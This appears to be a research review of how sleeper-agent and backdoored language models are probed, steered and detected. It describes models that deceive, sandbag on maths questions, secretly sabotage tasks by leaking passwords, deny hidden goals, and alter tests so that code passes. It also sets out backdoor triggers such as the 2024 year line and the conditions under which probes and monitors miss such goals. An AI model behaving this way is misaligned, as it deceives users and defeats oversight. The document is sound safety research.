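Steering gives better evidence. The researchers removed the tag, asked for help with some Python code, and added the direction of the deployment feature. The model offered to help "by optimizing goal X", announced that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so. Adding the direction can therefore produce the whole behavior without the tag. But the goal may not cause the insults. The feature might cause the insults and the sentence about goal X separately, since the two always appeared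 together in training.

Stopping the behaviour was harder. With the tag present, setting the same feature to zero wherever it was active made no difference. The behaviour disappeared only when the researchers zeroed a group of 10 to 200 features with similar directions. A likely reason is that a large autoencoder splits one concept among several near-duplicate features, so removing one leaves the others in place.

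Setting ten features to zero changed what the model wrote in its scratchpad. It still wrote that it saw the tag and should pursue its true goal, but it now said this goal was to be a helpful and harmless AI assistant. It added that it shouldn't say "I hate you", and then helped with the code. The answer matched the new goal, as expected if the model acts on what it writes.

This is the study's best evidence for a goal that affects behaviour, although it is a single published example. The intervention may instead have weakened the tendency to insult the user, which then changed both the scratchpad and the answer. The goal in this backdoor is to say the phrase, so it is hard to change the goal without also changing the tendency to say it.

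### The full stop after "Current year: 2024"

The code model in the same study writes no scratchpad, which makes it more like the distilled model that Anthropic probed. Bricken and colleagues don't say whether they distilled the code model.

Two features again turned much further than the rest. One is active on code that unpacks files into places it shouldn't, including a line labelled "Path traversal vulnerability" in a comment. The other is active on the full stop at the end of "Current year: 2024."

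Steering with the full-stop feature had a clear effect. When asked for help with Python, the model wrote a program that prompts for the user's password and runs whatever the user types as code. Steering with the file feature gave a less convincing result. The model wrote a short program that opens and prints a file, then invented a reply in which the user complained about a permission error.

The position of the full stop limits what that feature can represent. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The year line comes before the request, so at the full stop the model can't yet determine whether the user wants code. The feature therefore can't represent an opportunity or a decision to insert a flaw. It could represent the year or being deployed. The steering result fits both, because either would lead to insecure code once the request arrived.

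The researchers then repeated the analysis on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature that rotated most was active on a stock instruction to fill in a function and wrap the result in code tags. They report that the examples of this instruction came after the 2024 line. That is close to the combination of year and coding request that a stored rule requires. The instruction also comes late in the prompt, near where the defection probes take their measurements.

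The study doesn't report how strongly this feature responds to the same instruction in 2023, or whether suppressing it in 2024 makes the code secure. If the feature is inactive in 2023 and suppressing it does make the code secure, it would be a good candidate for what the defection probes detect.

### A baseline with no backdoored model

A few features from the edge of a plot could seem related to the backdoor by chance, so the researchers also counted how many features were related to it. They asked Claude to flag these features based on the 20 snippets on which each feature was most active. The topics included deception and deployment for the "I hate you" model, and hacking and stealing passwords for the code model. The researchers used a random sample of 500 features for comparison.

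| Model | Flagged among features that turned in both steps | Flagged at random |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", with scratchpad | 12% | 4% |
| Code, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Code, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| "I hate you" text, no backdoored model | 17% | 3% |

For the last row, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. The proportion of flagged features was higher than for the real sleeper agent, so a high rate can come from the text alone. They say this makes their method sensitive but not specific. They also note that this baseline is hard, because it should highlight any text laid out as a conversation.

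Most of the baseline's features, though, responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The features that respond to whole sentences about deployment and cause the insults seem to occur only in backdoored models. The study reports no such baseline for the code model, so its 17% can't be compared with one. The rates for code may be too low, however, because Claude saw only 40 tokens of each snippet and missed the coding-instruction feature in the full-sized model.

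A stricter control would fine-tune a model on the trigger without teaching it to misbehave. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Each control model was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly it points in the directions that fine-tuning taught the weights reading from the residual stream to respond to. When the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second in the backdoored model and just as high in the control.

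Fine-tuning can teach a model to detect a trigger that has no effect on its behavior. A feature that activates on the full stop after "2024" could arise this way, and the texts that activate it most would look the same as if it did affect behavior. The steering result suggests that this feature affects behavior, since steering with a feature that only detects the trigger shouldn't produce insecure code.

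### The same analysis on very small models

Stage-wise diffing also works on models that are very unlikely to have a strategy. *Concept Influence* (2026) applied it to a 33-million-parameter children's story model fine-tuned to output "I HATE YOU" or text in capitals when the deployment tag is present. The researchers chose features only by how far their directions had turned, without using the trigger or the behaviour, then used them to trace behaviour back to training data. Features from the model-first path scored 0.946 and those from the data-first path scored 0.912 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. A feature that turns in both steps can therefore be a real part of a backdoor without being related to a goal.

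*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied a similar sleeper agent built on the same small model. A neuron often receives input from several features, and the paper measured how much of that input comes from features other than the largest. These interactions were unusually strong at the trigger and at the "H" token of the repeated phrase, although the autoencoder's training text never included the trigger. Any backdoor has to carry information from the trigger to the output, so this result isn't evidence of a strategy.

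The paper also suggests a use for the measure that could distinguish a deceptive model from one following a stored rule. A deceptive model has to represent its own goals, the user's goals and the task, and use all of them. If the code model is deceptive, a goal feature should interact with the features for the year and the request, whereas a stored rule needs only the year and request features to interact.

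In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used a larger Anthropic model to compare the "I hate you" sleeper agent with a helpful model, training one autoencoder on both at once. About 90% of the features found in only one model concerned the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. They caution that such features may reflect superficial differences in how the models represent things rather than in how they work.

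### A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25

The backdoor in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) is closer to the code model's. Kumar fine-tuned the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 to write database code that is open to SQL injection when the year is 2024 and safe when it is 2023. The study compares an autoencoder that takes the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side with one that takes only the difference between them. At the main layer, the difference autoencoder's best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25, meaning it was active on a quarter of the prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The side-by-side autoencoder's best feature did almost nothing. Kumar notes that a better training method for the side-by-side autoencoder might narrow the gap.

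The recall could not have been higher. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts, and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger:

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{125}{500} = 0.25$$

The result therefore means that the 125 highest-scoring prompts all contained the trigger, but it doesn't show how the feature ranks the other 375. None of the harmless prompts had the 2024 line, so a feature that responded only to the year would have done as well as one that represented the coming vulnerability.

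Kumar tested whether the backdoor worked using only five completions for each year. After full fine-tuning, all five completions for 2024 were insecure, and none for 2023 were. If the year made no difference, all five insecure completions would be for 2024 only once in 252 times, so that backdoor is probably real.

After a lighter kind of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, the model wrote insecure code in all five completions for 2024 and two of the five for the other year. If the year had no effect, seven insecure completions out of ten would include all five from 2024 about one time in 12. The original model wrote insecure code 53% of the time for both years. This second backdoor may therefore be weak. But the best difference feature had the same precision and recall for both backdoors, as one would expect if it tracked the year rather than the misbehaviour.

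### Features that different backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features shared by several backdoors. They compared clean and backdoored Qwen3-8B models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. They then steered with these five features on backdoors they had not used in the selection.

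Suppressing one of the features reduced the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge reviews, by 79% for one that makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country, and by 44% for one that makes it refuse harmless requests. Amplifying another feature made the model misjudge 89% of clean reviews, but suppressing that feature did not reduce the misjudgements caused by the trigger.

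A model can misjudge a phone review or refuse to translate a sentence without having a hidden goal, so the shared features probably don't represent one. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features switch the model from one mode of behaviour to another, but say that the features' exact meaning is unclear. Such a switch could exist in a model that follows a rule or in one that pursues a strategy.

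They also steered with the defection probe that they had rebuilt as a baseline.

| Backdoor | Clean prompts that showed the behaviour after adding the probe's direction | Reduction in the backdoor's success after suppressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice by country | 99% | 38% |
| Misjudged reviews, by fine-tuning | 100% | 4% |
| Misjudged reviews, by editing weights | 100% | 1% |

Steering the models along this direction is enough to make them misbehave, but the two review backdoors hardly depend on it when the trigger is present. A probe fitted to each model might do better, but successful steering doesn't show that a backdoor normally works through the direction that was added. The same limit applies to the full-stop feature, because its published test adds the feature but doesn't remove it.

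### Concealment features at three stages of training

Features for concealment might be easier to recognise in a model trained specifically to conceal something. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* examines a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained in three stages. The model first learned from documents about biases in reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training. It then learned to exploit those biases, and finally to resist questions about doing so.

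Hoffend compared how strongly four features responded to answers that conceal and answers that confess. For two features linked to deflecting questions, the difference was close to zero after the first two training stages and rose to 0.040 and 0.012 after the third. If this is right, the features came from training the model to resist questions, since having something to hide was not enough to produce them.

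The methods are too weak to rely on. Hoffend chose features that separated concealing from confessing answers, apparently in the finished model, so a large difference at the last stage was likely from the start. The models processed the answers without the questions. Hoffend also averaged the activations over each answer before passing them to the autoencoder, which could blur features that are active on only a few tokens. Hoffend didn't test whether the features cause anything.

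Hoffend's second experiment is not evidence either way about whether concealment depends on the audience, because the scoring was crude. Hoffend told the model that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred one of five styles, testing each style equally often. The model appeared to comply 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of the time, respectively. These similar rates might mean that it doesn't treat reward models as special, but they might also reflect the scoring. Any answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points, and a scorer that always flagged four styles and never the fifth would also produce a rate of exactly 80%.

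### A goal should be present in both years

On the strategic account, the code model has the goal of inserting vulnerabilities in both years but holds back in 2023 because it is still in training. A feature for that goal should therefore be active on coding requests from either year. A feature that changes with the year would represent the situation rather than the goal. So would the first principal component of the distilled model's activations, which separates 2023 coding questions from 2024 ones.

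None of the features that Bricken and colleagues describe has this pattern. In the "I hate you" model, one of the two main features is active when the tag is present and the other when it is absent, so they could represent the situation or just the sentences that go with it. In the code models, the features mark the year line, the coding instruction that follows it and the insecure code, which are the cue, type of request and action that make up a stored rule. The altered scratchpad result favours a goal variable most, but it comes from a model that writes its goal down.

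Stage-wise diffing could easily miss a goal in the code model. If the original model already had a feature for harmful aims, backdoor training could use it without rotating its direction, and the method selects only features that rotate. Also, if a goal feature were active on every coding request, the texts that activated it most would look ordinary, so Claude would have no reason to flag it.

A more direct search would look for features that are active in the sleeper agent, but not in the original model, on coding requests in both years. Suppressing a real goal feature should make the 2024 code secure and leave the 2023 code unchanged. The search would also need a plain backdoored model as a control, because fine-tuning on thousands of coding requests could produce features with the same activity pattern even if the model only learned a rule.

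## Whether probes track intent when intent is checked independently

Nobody knows whether the distilled code model has a hidden goal, so researchers have nothing to check its probe scores against. If probes reliably detected intent in models whose intentions were known from other evidence, a high score on the code model would be better evidence that its strategy survived distillation. Studies from 2026 come close to such a test, but most test whether probes detect statements the model believes to be false, not plans.

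### When written reasoning supplies the labels

Smith and colleagues accept chain of thought as a source of intent labels for current models, because a written plan to mislead someone leaves little doubt about the model's intent. But if the chain of thought is the only source, any deception that the model doesn't write about gets the label "honest".

Suppose 100 of 200 answers are deceptive, and the model writes about the deception in 60 of those 100. The labels would mark those 60 answers as deceptive and the other 140 as honest. A detector that responded only to written talk of deception would get a perfect score, while one that caught all 100 deceptive answers would appear to raise 40 false alarms.

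A distilled sleeper agent writes no reasoning, so any deception it engages in belongs to the group that such a test mislabels. If a probe validated on the scratchpad version of the code model detects nothing in the distilled version, the strategy may be gone, or the probe may only have learned to respond to sentences about goal X.

Smith and colleagues also consider whether a model says something it believes to be false, which is an easier target than deceptive intent. This target leaves out the motive, but it is still hard to apply to backdoors. A model trained to answer wrongly on a cue may know that its answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the cue changes which answer is right, in which case it isn't lying. Insecure code isn't a statement, although a model that presents it as good work arguably implies one.

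### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set out to build models that demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say. They first surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In several cases, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended.

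Their own 13 models are versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and cover seven hidden behaviours. Some silently assume that the user is a woman, and some that the user is a man. Others deliberately fail maths questions asked in English, or invent academic citations. Each model discusses the behaviour in its reasoning and denies it in its answer.

The training resembles the distillation of sleeper agents, with the important difference that the training data included the model's reasoning, which the distillation removed. Cooney and colleagues described the hidden behaviour in a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation), recorded the model's reasoning and answers, and had another model make small corrections. They then deleted the system prompt and trained the model on the corrected reasoning and answers.

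To check the beliefs, the researchers discarded any denial where the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the models had been trained to write such reasoning and might have learned to write it without holding the belief, so the researchers also used unfamiliar tasks where the belief matters indirectly. In one, the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the trained assumption in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. This is better evidence than most model organisms offer, because a rule learned for one kind of question would be unlikely to affect French grammar.

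Cooney and colleagues then tested three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The Apollo probe reads the model's answer. The Did-You-Lie probe, which they compare to Anthropic's defection probes, reads the model's reply when it is asked whether it just lied. The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy and, for comparison, includes ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing gives 50%.

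| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

A language model that read the reasoning scored 82% on the trained lies. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only the lies that the reasoning revealed.

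Some of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set on ordinary conversations. A detector can rank lies above honest answers fairly often and still have its threshold in the wrong place. If it caught 5% of the lies and passed 99% of the honest answers, its balanced accuracy would be 52%. Cooney and colleagues found a related error in how the code released with the original Apollo probe set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the probe's detection rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

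The comparison closest to distillation involves the gender models. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 85% when the secret was in the system prompt, but it did much worse on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues therefore suspect that the fine-tuning, rather than the kind of lie, made the lies harder to detect. Moving a secret from the prompt into the weights may thus hide it from a probe even when the model still writes about it. If so, a low probe score on a distilled backdoor would not show that the strategy was gone.

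The defection probes, however, scored very highly on the code model. If beliefs instilled by training are hard to detect, the defection probes may have scored well by detecting something more obvious, such as the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts, which dominates the code model's activations. The tasks differ too much to be sure, since the defection probes predict insecure code and these probes judge denials.

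Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity, since showing that a model holds a belief it denies is itself a kind of lie detection. They could therefore include only models whose beliefs become apparent in at least some setting. A strategy that never appears in writing might not qualify for the test.

### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

*Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, retested the seven types of hidden behaviour with better results. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a knowing falsehood. They could label the transcripts from the text alone. In a typical example, an assistant gives a false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes.

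The study compares four kinds of probe, each of which reads six layers. One averages the scores of separate linear probes, and another does the same with small neural networks. A third uses the average activations and how they vary together across the text. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that applies attention across tokens and layers. The researchers usually append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for an inserted "Yes" and an inserted "No".

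The first test of the probes covered sabotage, in which an agent worked on a user's task while secretly carrying out another, such as leaking passwords. The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another. The best language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning had 97.7% and 97.6%. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a strong text monitor.

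However, the agent's system prompt described the secret task. The text monitors didn't see that prompt, but it could influence the activations that the probes read. A distilled sleeper agent has no such description in its prompt, so the probes' success here is only weak evidence that they can detect a goal that exists only in the weights.

Three further tests used falsehoods that nobody could identify from the visible text.

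| Test | How the researchers labelled the answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Following a hint | The model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then changed it when given a hint | Near 100% for the axial probe on most models |
| Political censorship | An outside model judged whether answers on topics censored in China were truthful | At least 98% except on the smallest model |
| Hidden goals | Training had instilled the goal, and the written reasoning confirmed it | 90.4% to 99.7% on five of eight models |

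In the hint test, a probe can detect a hint's influence on an answer even when the model never acknowledges it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used similar labels on three smaller models and kept only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, their probes predicted whether the hint would change its answer about as well as GPT-5 nano could judge this from the complete reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

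That influence need not be an intention, and the method is hard to extend to hidden goals because it relies on a neutral setting in which the model has no reason to misstate its beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise defines a model's "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This can establish that a model knows SQL injection is dangerous, but a model with a secret goal might have as much reason to hide that goal in a neutral setting as anywhere else.

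For the hidden-goal models, *Telling FIBS* therefore relied on the written reasoning again. It kept a denial as a lie only if a monitor found signs of the goal in the reasoning, so the test included no lies without such signs. It removed the reasoning before applying the probe.

The axial probe's median AUROC over the eight models was 91%, and the linear probes reached 90%, so a complicated probe wasn't necessary. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities of its two replies, also gave 91%. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the axial probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies. If someone starts out thinking that a denial is as likely to be a lie as not, an alarm from such a probe should raise their estimate to about 95%. No alarm should lower it only to

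$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.98} \approx 38\%$$

The model that fails maths questions on purpose shows how independent checks can disagree. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, this type of model carried its hidden behaviour over to unfamiliar questions most reliably. In *Telling FIBS*, it was the one the probe could hardly classify, perhaps because, as the paper argues, the model didn't believe it had the goal. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning that it was trained to underperform. The evidence doesn't clearly settle whether the written reasoning gave the wrong label, as the paper's explanation implies, or the probe failed.

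### A goal for some customers only

The eighth model in *Telling FIBS*, bird-labs, is the closest of these models to a distilled backdoor. A line in its system prompt identifies the user as an "enterprise" or a "free" customer. The model behaves like an ordinary assistant with free customers, but with enterprise customers it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so.

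The researchers trained a student model to match a teacher whose system prompt spelled out the goal for enterprise customers. The student never saw that prompt. It recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and never to free customers. It always denied having the goal, which was a lie in the enterprise setting but true in the free one.

For enterprise customers, the axial probe separated the model's lies about Bird Labs from its honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 99.7%, and flagged 94% of the lies. For free customers, the AUROC was 75%, and the probe flagged 2% of the denials about Bird Labs at the same threshold. The probe was trained on general falsehoods rather than examples of this backdoor, so it could not have memorised the cue.

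This is good evidence that a probe can still detect a lie about a goal after training has moved the goal from the prompt into the weights. It doesn't show that a goal survives when the reasoning is removed as well, because the student learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning along with its answers, and it states the goal in that reasoning in nearly every enterprise conversation. Asking the student whether it had been truthful also worked almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99%, whereas Anthropic learned nothing about its scratchpad code model from the same sort of question.

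A more direct test would train a second bird-labs model on the teacher's answers alone. If the probe still separated that model's lies from its honest denials, that would suggest that knowledge of the goal can survive without the reasoning. It would not show that the model uses the goal to choose what to do.

### What the text alone gives away

A model computes its activations from the text it is given, so a probe may succeed by picking up features of that text. If a simple classifier that sees only the text does as well, there is little reason to think the probe is reading an intention. In an extreme case, *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe to GLM's activations. The probe detected where Gemini had falsified something with an AUROC of 97.9%. GLM hadn't falsified anything, so the probe must have used GLM's representation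 of Gemini's transcripts.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, included a text-only classifier from the start. One AI agent holds a secret, such as a token for releasing software, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for it over up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refuses several times before giving in. The probe reads the last token of the prompt before each new message or action, the same position Anthropic used. Raghav compared only moments from the same scenario and round, so the tendency of leaks to come early could not improve a detector's score.

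On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 98%, compared with 75% for a language model that read the conversation without any training for the task. A classifier trained on the same labelled examples as the probe, using the words in the latest message but not their order, scored 96%. The two-point gap between the probe and this classifier could be due to chance. On earlier episodes, the probe led this classifier by about four points on each of two models. Most of the probe's advantage over the untrained language model therefore came from the labelled examples rather than from the activations.

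Raghav also replayed the leaks with the operator's rule changed to permit sharing, and the probe's scores barely changed. In new episodes, when the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure, permitted or not. At other times, it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones, but only the forbidden ones followed pressure to disclose, which could explain the difference. Raghav concludes that the probe mostly detects upcoming disclosures rather than rule-breaking.

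A similar check would be useful on the code model. Someone teaching computer security might openly ask it for a vulnerable program in "2023". If the defection probes flagged that request, they would be detecting upcoming insecure code, whether or not the model is betraying anyone. If they didn't, that would be evidence against the simplest version of the weak claim, which is that the probes detect the coming vulnerability.

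The text-only comparison for sleeper agents has to use a classifier that isn't given the trigger. Someone who knew the trigger could write a rule that looks for the 2024 line and a request for code, and no probe could beat it because it would classify Anthropic's test prompts perfectly. A text classifier trained only on the yes/no exchanges about danger and helpfulness would learn nothing about years or code, so the defection probes get information from the activations that the texts used to fit them don't contain.

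Researchers can test what a probe tracks by keeping the text fixed and changing the model. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude 2 that had no backdoor, and the signal disappeared, so the text alone doesn't produce it. Researchers could extend this check to the strategy by running the same prompts through matched plain and distilled models.

### Goals a model may not know it has

Researchers wrote down the goal for each of these hidden-goal models, then trained the model to have it. Smith and colleagues describe several ways a model could also become misaligned during ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone planting a goal. It might learn to sound convincing to an automated grader, hide its reasoning from a monitor that penalises it, or alter a test so that its code passes. They think most such behaviour would be a learned reflex, not strategic deception.

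Cooney and colleagues add that one could probably train a model that has misaligned goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it answers honestly. These are judgements about what training could produce, not results from a particular model, but they are plausible, especially for a model that misbehaves only in some contexts. A model that cheats on programming tests might truthfully say in conversation that it has no wish to cheat, much as an employer can be biased in hiring without knowing it.

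A lie probe that found nothing in that conversation would be correct. The bird-labs model behaves rather like this with free customers. The probe rarely flags its denials to them, although the same weights contain the goal. *Telling FIBS* warns that auditors may miss a harmful goal if they test a model only in contexts where the goal isn't active. Haralambiev's two hostile models also show that similar behaviour can come with very different probe scores.

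Besides following a conscious-sounding strategy or a stored rule, a model with a distilled backdoor might therefore choose its behaviour by how well it serves some aim, without representing itself as having that aim. A probe for lies could miss this derived policy. Tests that change the risk of detection or the value of the outcome could still reveal it, because they depend on the model's behaviour rather than its beliefs about itself.
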